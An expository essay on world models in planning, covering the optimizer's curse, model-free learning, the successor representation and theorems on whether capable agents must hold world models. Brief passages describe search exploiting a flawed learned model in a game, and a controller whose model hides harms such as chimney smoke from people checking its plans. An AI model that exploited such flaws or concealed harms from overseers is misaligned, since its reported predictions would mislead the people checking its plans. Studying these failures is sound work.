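Planning doesn't require a model that predicts everything. Researchers call a model value equivalent if it gives the same expected rewards as the real environment for every policy under consideration. MuZero uses this approach for its hidden states.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues prove that overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is good for planning. A model can be completely wrong about the next state and still give every policy its correct value, for instance if it errs only on the colours of passing cars. Even an almost perfect model can lead to the wrong action, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly tied plans.

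What a model can leave out depends on the rewards. A heating controller whose reward covers only room temperature and fuel costs can plan well with a model that omits the smoke from its chimney. The model will be value equivalent even though the smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The omission can also mislead anyone who checks plans by reading the model's predictions. They will find no smoke and may conclude that the plans are clean, although the model cannot represent smoke. A safety check of this kind needs a model that covers the harms the checker cares about, even if those harms don't affect the planner's reward.

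When people write a world model by hand in logic, a description of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They were trying to prove that a person could hold a telephone conversation, and found that they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 50 actions and 100 facts, a programmer might need thousands of statements about what does not change.

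Many planning programs assume that an action changes only what its description lists. Pearl calls this assumption the delta rule and objects that it ignores indirect effects. If the description of "open the window" lists only that the window is then open, the program will predict that the papers on the desk stay where they are, even on a windy day. The programmer could add the papers to the list, but would then have to add the curtains and the candle too.

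Pearl's solution is to describe mechanisms instead of listing the effects of each action. For example, a model might describe how an open window and wind produce a draught, and what a draught does to loose paper. An action overrides the mechanism that normally sets one variable and leaves the other mechanisms in place, so its indirect effects follow from the rest of the model. Similarly, an engineer with a circuit diagram can work out what replacing a component would do without a separate entry for every possible repair. A planner can therefore predict what opening the window will do to the papers if its model contains both papers and draughts, but the heating controller still can't predict smoke because its model has no variable for it.

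### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The plan a planner picks is likely to turn out worse than its model predicted, even if the model's errors for each plan average out to zero. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, and a high estimate is more likely than others to contain a large error in the plan's favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) describe this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

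The size of the disappointment is easy to derive when all the plans have the same true value, say 0, and each estimate adds independent noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one estimate falls below x, and φ(x) the corresponding density. The highest of n estimates is below x only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the highest estimate, n × φ(x) × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, and its average is

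∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

The integral runs over all values of x. Every plan's true value is 0, so the result is also the average amount by which the winning plan is overestimated.

| Number of plans | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The optimism does not depend on the normal distribution or on independence. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. The size of the optimism does depend on these assumptions. For example, if a model overrates every plan by the same amount, searching through more plans adds nothing to the error. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* revised some of their simulated figures but confirmed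 that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

When the plans are equally good, the curse leads only to disappointment. It does more harm when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the planner knows that a familiar plan is worth exactly 1. Nine untried plans are each worth 0, but the planner's estimates of them have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will prefer an untried plan whenever any of those nine estimates exceeds 1, which happens 79% of the time. With 99 untried plans, this is almost certain. Searching more plans makes the choice worse here because it gives the planner more chances to overestimate an inferior one.

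Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what similar plans have usually been worth, and moving unreliable estimates further. If untried plans have typically been worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the planner should halve each of the nine estimates. An untried plan then needs an original estimate above 2 to be chosen, and the planner makes the mistake only 19% of the time. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to choose the best option or to estimate how good the chosen option is.

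### When search finds the model's mistakes

A learned model is usually least reliable in situations that were rare in its training data. A search that ranks plans only by predicted reward doesn't account for this, so it will favor plans that lead to those situations if the model overestimates their reward. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a case in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then searched for a good controller using only the network's predictions. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

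In early experiments, the search found controllers that moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and could make a fireball disappear as it formed. These moves exploited a flaw in the model and didn't work in the real game. The researchers made the predictions more random, so that such flaws were harder to rely on. With very little randomness, controllers survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 for random play. At the best setting, they survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Search can exploit a flawed score in a similar way, even when the predictions are right.

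Other common precautions are to plan only a few steps ahead inside the model and to subtract a penalty where the model's predictions are uncertain. AdaWM, a 2025 system for autonomous driving, checks whether the world model or the policy fits a new environment badly and retrains that part.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues ask when a system should act on its model. They prove that even unlimited records of a system's ordinary behaviour may not show whether its model or its decision rule is responsible for poor results, because the answer can depend on an action the system never took. In their simulations, diagnoses based on these records alone were correct 50.25% of the time, about as often as guesses would be. Testing the untried action raised this to 100%.

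The Dual-Frontier rule compares the model's proposal with what the system would otherwise have done. It accepts the proposal only if the predicted gain exceeds the limit on the model's error plus the limit on the error in estimating the gain. If the gain looks promising but the model's error could cancel it out, the system gathers more evidence about the model. If the errors stay within their limits, the system can replan at every step without its expected reward falling below that of its original behaviour. The guarantee covers only reward, so the rule would not count smoke from the heating controller's chimney against a proposal.

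In small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 requests. Confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many tests. Another version used two language models that had to call software tools correctly, and a separate world model that predicted the consequences and proposed a revised action. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks.

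| Language model and benchmark | Original action | Always using the revision | Dual-Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BFCL v4 | 69.12 | 22.50 | 78.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, API-Bank | 64.96 | 66.73 | 98.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NexusRaven | 56.29 | 63.21 | 98.11 |
| Qwen3-8B, BFCL v4 | 76.38 | 21.88 | 79.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, API-Bank | 71.26 | 67.52 | 98.92 |
| Qwen3-8B, NexusRaven | 74.21 | 62.58 | 97.80 |

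Always following the world model caused a severe drop on BFCL v4 and made Qwen3-8B worse on all three benchmarks. The scores near 98% need independent confirmation. The rule only chooses between the original action and the revision, so on API-Bank at least one of the two must have been right almost every time, and the rule must have almost always picked it. The drop on BFCL v4 is easier to believe, since it only requires the world model to be wrong often. The paper is a preprint still under review, and both language models are small by 2026 standards.

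## Acting well without predicting at the moment of choice

If following a poor world model can be worse than having none, a designer might leave the model out, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks did at MIT. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he complained that AI researchers had spent thirty years on programs that manipulate symbols with little connection to anything physical. He wanted robots to look at the world instead of storing a description of it. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

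His first robot, Allen, had no map. Each sonar echo acted as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and the robot moved in the direction of the sum of these forces. A second layer of control added a random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third picked out distant places and steered towards them. The third layer measured how far the robot had actually moved and corrected the heading, without calculating what the other layers would do. Two later robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars whose whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One part of the program drew them towards moving objects and another stopped them from colliding with anything, so they chased things without hitting them, although neither part was designed to do that.

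The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes Brooks as rejecting explicit representations of goals inside the machine but allowing partial models of the world.

His slogan holds for the present state of the world, but a choice depends on what would happen next. A robot at the top of a staircase can sense the drop, but it can't sense a fall that hasn't happened. It stays safe because its designer foresaw the fall and gave it a reflex to stop, much as the designer of the rule-following taxi worked out in advance when it should brake. Without such a designer, the robot could learn an action's consequences from the world only by taking the action.

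### Learning from results

Model-free reinforcement learning does this. The system tries actions and keeps a score for each one, which it adjusts according to what follows. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* gives the standard rule for scoring states, called temporal-difference learning. For actions it becomes

new score = old score + α × (r + γ × V(s') − old score)

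Here r is the reward just received, and V(s') is the score of the state the action led to. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the score. The part in brackets is the error, which measures how much better or worse things went than the old score implied.

Suppose a rat in a maze gives a score of 4 to turning left at a junction. The turn brings no food itself, but it leads to a corner with a score of 10, where there is food. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new score is

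4 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4) = 4.5

After many more runs, the score approaches 9. It is a kind of prediction because it estimates future reward, but it doesn't include where the turn leads or what the rat will find there, so the rat has no world model.

A rat that learns this way adapts slowly when the maze changes. Suppose the experimenter takes away the food just after this update. On the next run, the score for turning left rises to 4.95, because the corner still has its old score. The rat then finds no food, and the corner's score drops to 9. On the run after that, the score for turning left rises again, to 5.27, even though the rat has already found the corner empty. The rat has to run the maze many more times before that score reflects the loss. A rat with a world model could stop turning left as soon as it had found the corner empty.

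Natural selection can produce useful behavior without predictions or even a score. In the simplest model, if carriers of a gene leave 1% more offspring than non-carriers, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation. The gene then needs about 1,390 generations to spread from one animal in a thousand to all but one in a thousand. No part of this process predicts the gene's effects. The gene's spread depends on how many offspring its carriers actually leave, and many of them die without leaving any.

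### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether hard problems need planning, even if reflexes and habits are enough for mazes. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to estimate the chance of winning from a given position and legal move. To play, the program gets an estimate for every legal move and picks the move with the highest one, without working through the opponent's possible replies.

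The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles that each required a sequence of correct moves. AlphaZero solved 95.6% with 400 simulations per move. Memorization cannot explain the network's result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Playing on would hurt the network because it was poor at finishing games. The researchers had labelled every forced win as 100%, however many moves it took, so the network might drift from one winning line to another until it made a mistake. To prevent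 this, they used Stockfish's search to choose among the top five moves, but only when all five looked almost certain to win.

Search played a much larger part in the training. Stockfish 16, which searches, produced all 15.3 billion estimates of move quality that the network learned from. At a twentieth of a second each, they took about 24 years of computing time. The network imitates Stockfish imperfectly. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish was rated 412 points higher with the same time limit it had used for the estimates, a gap at which the stronger player usually scores about 90% of the available game points. Search also helps networks that learned in other ways. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, was rated 2418 when it used only its network's values and 2858 with 400 simulations per move.

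The network's skill therefore depends on a great deal of prediction, nearly all of it done before the game. Some prediction may also happen inside the network during play, as researchers have found in other networks not designed to plan. The labels are also based on the assumption that both players want to win, so the network, like MuZero, would need retraining if the rules changed so that delivering checkmate lost the game.

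The robots, the rat and the chess network act well because something has already linked their actions to results. Brooks chose the robots' reflexes, rewards adjusted the rat's scores, and Stockfish rated the chess moves. Natural selection did the same for inherited behaviour. Such a policy works as long as actions keep having the same results and those results are still wanted. Experimenters can therefore distinguish it from planning by changing what an action leads to or whether its result is wanted.

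### Making the reward unattractive

The experiment that put rats off their sucrose pellets used outcome devaluation, which changes how much an animal wants a result. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers that deliver differently flavoured pellets. The experimenter pairs one flavour with illness away from the levers, then lets the rat press either lever without delivering any pellets. A rat that expects a particular flavour from each lever will avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness. A rat that relies on stored scores will press both equally, since pressing each one has been rewarded. The second lever is a control, because a rat that the illness had only made less hungry or less active would press both levers less.

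*Stimulus control of habits* shows that withholding the pellets matters a great deal. In a test without pellets, rats that had been through the sickness treatment pressed as much as those that had not. When pressing delivered pellets again, the treated rats pressed less. They had evidently disliked the pellets already, but this did not affect their pressing until the pellets were in front of them.

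Long training does not always turn an action into a habit, so the number of repetitions is a poor guide to whether one has formed. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions and still pressed less after drinking alcohol than after drinking sugar solution. With further training, some had become less sensitive to having already drunk alcohol, but others had become more sensitive. One likely reason the rats still adjusted their pressing is that faster pressing earned them more alcohol, which tends to keep animals sensitive to what they are working for.

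### Choices after a rare event

An experimenter can spoil a particular reward only once or twice before the animal's history complicates the results. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests people for planning repeatedly. Their 17 participants each completed about 200 trials. On each trial, they chose between two Tibetan characters, and the choice led to one of two coloured screens. Each screen offered two more options, which paid money with different probabilities.

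For example, one character might have led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, while the other did the reverse. These percentages stayed fixed, but the chances of winning money drifted, so participants had to keep learning.

Suppose someone picks the "pink" character, which leads to the blue screen only 30% of the time, but reaches the blue screen and wins. Habit favours picking "pink" again because that choice ended in a win. Planning favours the other character, which leads to the blue screen 70% of the time. If the win raises the estimated value of the blue screen by 0.10, the value of the "pink" character rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, while the other's rises by 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07.

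| What happened on the last trial | Habit favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | The same character | The same character |
| Usual screen, no win | The other character | The other character |
| Unusual screen, win | The same character | The other character |
| Unusual screen, no win | The other character | The same character |

The participants' choices showed both patterns. A win made people more likely to repeat their choice, but the effect also depended on whether they had reached the usual screen. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for stored scores and 39% for planning. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free learning, also reflected both methods, in a balance that roughly matched how much each person planned.

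The 39% may be weak evidence of how well people can plan, because planning earned nothing extra in this task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, agents that planned won money on 55.7% of trials, and agents that used stored scores won on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds no advantage for planning. When Akam and colleagues simplified the task and made the good options better, the figures rose to 64.9% for planning and 59.4% for stored scores.

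Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people who received more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices. Many participants misunderstand the task, and planning with a wrong model can look like a mixture of planning and habit. But some people who understand the task may not use that knowledge. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found signs of this knowledge in participants' mouse movements, even when their choices showed no planning.

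A habit can also look like planning. Someone could learn the rule "after a win on blue, pick the character that usually leads to blue", and a similar rule for each other outcome. Akam and colleagues show that a model-free system can learn such rules from rewards alone, and that its choices then look model-based. The task can therefore rule out the simplest kind of habit, but not every policy that works without prediction. To rule out the others, an experimenter would have to change something the learned rules don't cover, such as which screen each character usually leads to.

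### Storing where actions lead

Some methods fall between habit and planning. The best known is the successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* traces to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. For each state, the system stores how often it expects to visit every other state later on. It then calculates the value of a state as

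V(s) = Σ M(s, s') × R(s'), summed over every state s'

M(s, s') is the expected number of visits to s' after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s') is the reward in s'. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out that a system can learn M by temporal-difference learning. The system therefore needs no model of individual steps.

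Suppose a left door leads through a hall to a room with 10 coins, and a right door leads through another hall to a room with 1 coin. Someone learns this by walking both routes. Later they start from the halls, without using the doors, and discover either that the coins have swapped rooms or that the halls now lead to the opposite rooms. In both cases, the right door becomes the better choice. The table gives the value each method assigns to the doors, ignoring the discount for delay.

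| Method | After the coins swap | After the halls swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | Left 10, right 1 | Left 10, right 1 |
| Successor representation | Left 1, right 10 | Left 10, right 1 |
| World model | Left 1, right 10 | Left 1, right 10 |

Stored scores are wrong in both cases because the person hasn't used the doors since the change. The successor representation handles the new rewards because only the values of R in the sum need to be replaced. It fails when the halls swap because M still links the left door to the room it used to lead to.

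*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment much like this, with sequences of images in place of the doors and rooms. The 58 participants changed their preferences after both kinds of swap, but changed them more when the rewards had swapped. Stored scores would have produced no change, and pure planning would have produced equal changes. Participants also took longer to answer when the links between images had swapped. The researchers conclude that people combine a successor representation with some planning. A second experiment, in which participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, supported this conclusion. How people acquire the representation is still unknown, according to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025).

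Making a reward unattractive changes R but not M, so an animal with a successor representation will stop pressing just as a planner would. This makes a devaluation experiment weaker evidence of planning. The visits stored in M depend on the system's past behavior. If it has nearly always turned left at some junction, M contains few visits to anything on the right, and a large new reward there will hardly affect the value of going to the junction.

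### When a system still needs to predict

A system can choose well without predicting anything at the time, and its choice doesn't always depend on predictions made beforehand. Stockfish made such predictions for the chess network, but natural selection and model-free learning use trials in the real world instead. According to some theorems, a system competent at enough different goals must still contain a world model, but the maze rat has only one goal.

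A new situation doesn't always call for prediction either, since the chess network played well in positions it had never encountered. But when an action no longer has its old results, or the goal changes in a way the stored values don't cover, the system must predict or go through new trials, and some trials are too slow or too dangerous. A haulage company can't test whether a damaged bridge will still carry its lorries by sending them across until one falls. Natural selection can continue despite such losses because it works on whole populations. Even so, as Arbital points out, it eventually produced human beings, who can predict whether the bridge will hold without sending a lorry across.

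## Theorems on whether capable agents must hold a world model

A rat that only runs one maze can manage without a world model. It is less clear whether a system with many different goals could. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that a system, which they usually call an agent, must have a model of its environment to perform well. The first attempt proved much less than its title implied. The recent proofs are sounder, but they show only that an agent contains information about its environment, not that it contains a working planner.

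### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps some result steady, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, argue that designing a good regulator always means making a model, a step engineers had regarded as optional. They claim that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which normally means that the parts of the two match one to one. They conclude that a living brain, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

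Conant and Ashby measure success by entropy, which is higher the less predictable the result is. A room's temperature has an entropy of 1 bit if it is 20 °C half the time and 15 °C the other half, 0.47 bits if it is 20 °C nine-tenths of the time and 15 °C the rest, and zero if it never changes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that their theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes entropy must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it assigns a response to each state.

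But a policy can assign the same response to every state. Suppose a lamp has to light a corridor that has a window. Keeping the lamp always on works day and night, and no policy could be simpler. This policy meets the theorem's conditions, but nobody could learn from the lamp's behaviour whether it is dark outside or when the sun will rise. Entropy also doesn't depend on which result the regulator produces, so a room that stays at 60 °C does as well as one that stays at 20 °C.

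### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a theorem that would not apply to something as simple as a lamp. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) that stay the same over time. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, though it may need several attempts. They define a world model as an estimate of all the transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

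The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, called sub-goals, and a goal can also allow alternatives. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each repair step is to work and how likely the robot is to find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

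The researchers allow the agent a failure rate δ, which limits its regret, or how far it falls short of the best achievable performance. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability that any policy could reach. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The researchers assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

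### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a method for getting the transition probabilities out of such an agent by offering it choices. Suppose a robot stands at a stiff door, and one push opens the door with probability 0.3. Someone who doesn't know this number can find it as follows:

1. They give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can start by turning left and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can start by turning right and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times.
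2. They note only whether the robot turns left or right, because that commits it to one alternative.
3. They repeat the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k".
4. They divide the k at which it switched by ten.

The robot can always get back to the door for the next push, so its chance of success depends only on the door.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better choice |
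|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

A perfect robot switches at k = 3, which gives the right answer of 0.3. It would also switch at 3 if the door opened 35% of the time, so ten pushes give the same result for both doors. With a hundred pushes, the robot would switch at 30 for the first door and 35 for the second.

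An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the worse alternative as long as that has at least half the better one's chance of success. So it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. With δ = 0.1, it still has to switch at 3.

The general limit on the error takes only a few steps to derive. Let X be the number of openings in m pushes, and write P for the probability that one push opens the door. If the robot switches at k, its choices imply that the probability of k or more openings and the probability of k or fewer are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that X is at least t standard deviations above its average is no more than 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the average. So k can be at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the average, mP. One standard deviation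 is √(mP(1 − P)), and dividing by m gives the largest possible error in the estimate:

√( P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for what the door does, and the first turn adds another. The depth n is therefore 2m + 1, and in terms of depth the limit is

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives its value for P = 0.5, where the limit is largest.

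| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.071 |

At depth 11 the guarantee is weak even for a good agent, since with an error of 0.24 an even chance could be estimated as about one in four. Greater depth helps more than a lower failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 must still encode the probability to within 0.071.

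The theorem may not cover rare events. At depth 101 the robot makes 50 pushes, and an event with probability 0.01 per push has about a 0.61 chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never happening. A perfect robot therefore chooses "at most 0", as it would if the event were impossible. So an agent can be competent at goals of this depth without having learned that the event ever happens, which matters if the event is an injury.

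The method produces a world model from a policy and a set of goals. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does, produces a goal from a policy and a world model. Older theorems, such as one the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954, show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. Richens and colleagues object that such beliefs need not be true. It may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts completely at random, even though it has learned nothing about its environment.

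### Testing the method

To try this out, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on records of random actions in this world, using ten agents for each length of record. Then they estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' first actions alone, using a simpler version of the method. These were the average errors:

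| Steps in the training record | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals barely improved the estimates for the agents with the least training. A record of 500 steps contains only about five tries of each action in each state, so these agents' own estimates were probably poor, and deeper goals could not correct them.

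Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover any of the agents. The estimates were still fairly accurate, as long as the agent did well on average. This is encouraging for using the method on real systems, which will also fail some goals completely.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether capable agents must have world models, because the researchers built these agents with one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its record and used them to plan. The extraction used only the agent's choices, so it fairly tested whether the method can find a model that is already there. Testing whether model-free training produces a world model would require agents that start without one.

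### Agents with only immediate goals

When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove that any other method would fail here too. An agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach at the very next step, yet its policy provides no information about the transition probabilities.

Suppose a machine has two buttons that pay out with the same probability. Pressing the left one is optimal whether that probability is 10% or 90%. An agent with immediate goals only needs to know which action is most likely to reach a given set of states, not how likely that action is to succeed. Some safety proposals would restrict AI systems to immediate goals.

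A questioner can learn more from longer goals because the agent must judge an action against a standard that the questioner can vary. The door robot has to weigh the door's chance of opening against each value of k, so its choices show how likely the door is to open.

### Agents that randomize or cannot see

The proof applies only to an agent that sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, though each extension has a drawback.

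For an agent that chooses at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. Suppose the door robot tosses a coin to decide between its two alternatives. If one of them succeeds with probability F, the other succeeds with probability 1 − F, so the robot's overall chance is ½F + ½(1 − F) = ½, whatever the door is like. No robot can do better than 1, so the coin-tosser always achieves at least half of the best possible result, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that failure rate, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough. The limit on the error after m tries becomes

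√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 at depth 101, this is 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

The result for agents that cannot see the whole state applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so a blind robot that moves at random will eventually push the door as many times as the goal requires. The robot needs knowledge only for its first decision, between "at most k" and "more than k". To choose well, it must have the right probability for a door that it cannot recognise.

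Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on goals that refer to the real states, so the robot can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal robot wouldn't need to know anything about its world. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false. The extension therefore applies to agents with an unusual kind of goal, and it is weak evidence about a robot whose owner judges it by what its cameras record.

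Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. With ten pushes, the original goal combines 1,024 sequences of openings and failures. The new version compares only two sequences, such as one opening against k failures in a row. For the door, one opening has probability 0.3, while two, three and four failures in a row have probabilities 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24. The robot switches from the failures to the opening at k = 4, so P must lie between 0.276 and 0.318. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get deeper, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. This version again needs an agent that does not randomize, but the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals.

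### Agents that do well on average

Both theorems so far require some competence at every goal in the set, which the agents in the 20-state experiment lacked. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent's average regret over a set of test goals is low, and allows the agent to choose at random. He calls his results selection theorems because they derive facts about an agent's internal structure from how well it performs.

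The proof treats each choice as a bet between two alternatives. If one succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, an agent that picks the worse one 15% of the time succeeds with probability 0.675, 10% below the best possible result. Low regret therefore means the agent seldom picks the wrong side of a clear bet. It may still often pick the wrong side of a close one, since an agent that always picked 0.49 over 0.51 would be less than 4% below the best possible result.

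If a bet counts as clear when the better alternative succeeds at least 75% of the time, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

1.73/√m + 1.5 × d

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where d is the average regret and m is again the number of tries. With 10,000 tries and an average regret of 0.01, the two terms add up to about 0.03.

In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, deeper goals can make the error as small as we like, whatever the failure rate, but they can't do so here. A different threshold for clear bets can lower the 1.5 only towards 1, so an agent with an average regret of 0.1 could still have an average error of at least 0.1. The weaker assumption allows this because such an agent could be completely wrong about a tenth of the transitions.

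For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi uses goals about what they will observe, which avoids the oddity of the blind robot. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to certain observations. Low average regret again means it gets most of the clear bets right. But it would bet "yes" whether the probability was 0.6 or 0.9, so simple bets don't reveal the exact probability. To estimate it, the questioner offers a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of d, the average squared error is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and no regret give a typical error of at most 0.05, and an average regret of 0.01 raises that limit to 0.15.

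The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose the road ahead looks the same to a driver in two equally common situations. In one, she has just seen a car coming up beside her, and the next lane will be clear with probability 0.25. In the other, she has not, and the probability is 0.75. If her memory doesn't distinguish the two situations, she has to bet the same way in both, and her average regret is one third however she bets. To have less average regret, she must remember whether she saw the car.

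Nayebi extends this to agents working under changing conditions, which must keep track of any condition that reverses the best bet. He compares the variables that track these conditions to emotions, but this is an analogy, because the proof requires only a memory that distinguishes the conditions.

Nayebi also deals with the problem of the lamp. An agent that always answers "yes" has very little regret if the right answer is nearly always "yes". He therefore requires the tests to include a share of clear bets on each side, so that no constant answer can do well. But he adds that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes situations its goals never test. If nobody tests whether a delivery agent can predict injuries, its success at deliveries is no evidence that it can.

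### Which causes the model covers

The recovered probabilities describe what happens when the agent acts, so they are the do(a) kind that planning needs, provided the environment's own transition probabilities are too. They may not show which of the things that change together cause which. The picnic planner, for example, could rely on the barometer without knowing about air pressure, as long as nobody tampered with the needle. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes like this tampering must have learned a causal model, so coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals.

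The probabilities also don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with an example that amounts to two machines, each with two buttons, a lamp and a hidden coin. In the first machine, either button lights the lamp if the coin has landed heads. In the second, the left button lights it on tails and the right button on heads. Every button lights the lamp half the time. If someone presses the left button and the lamp comes on, the right button would also have lit it in the first machine, but not in the second. A planner can choose well without knowing which machine it has, since only the chances for the next press matter, but working out whether a different action would have prevented an accident requires this kind of knowledge.

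### From information to planning

Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude in *General agents need world models*, a conference summary of the 2025 paper, that there is no model-free path to general AI. They are partly replying to Brooks, who thought robots could use the world as its own model. However, the theorem doesn't rule out such a path if "model-free" describes how a system learns. A system could learn from rewards alone, become competent at enough goals, and end up with a policy that encodes the transition probabilities.

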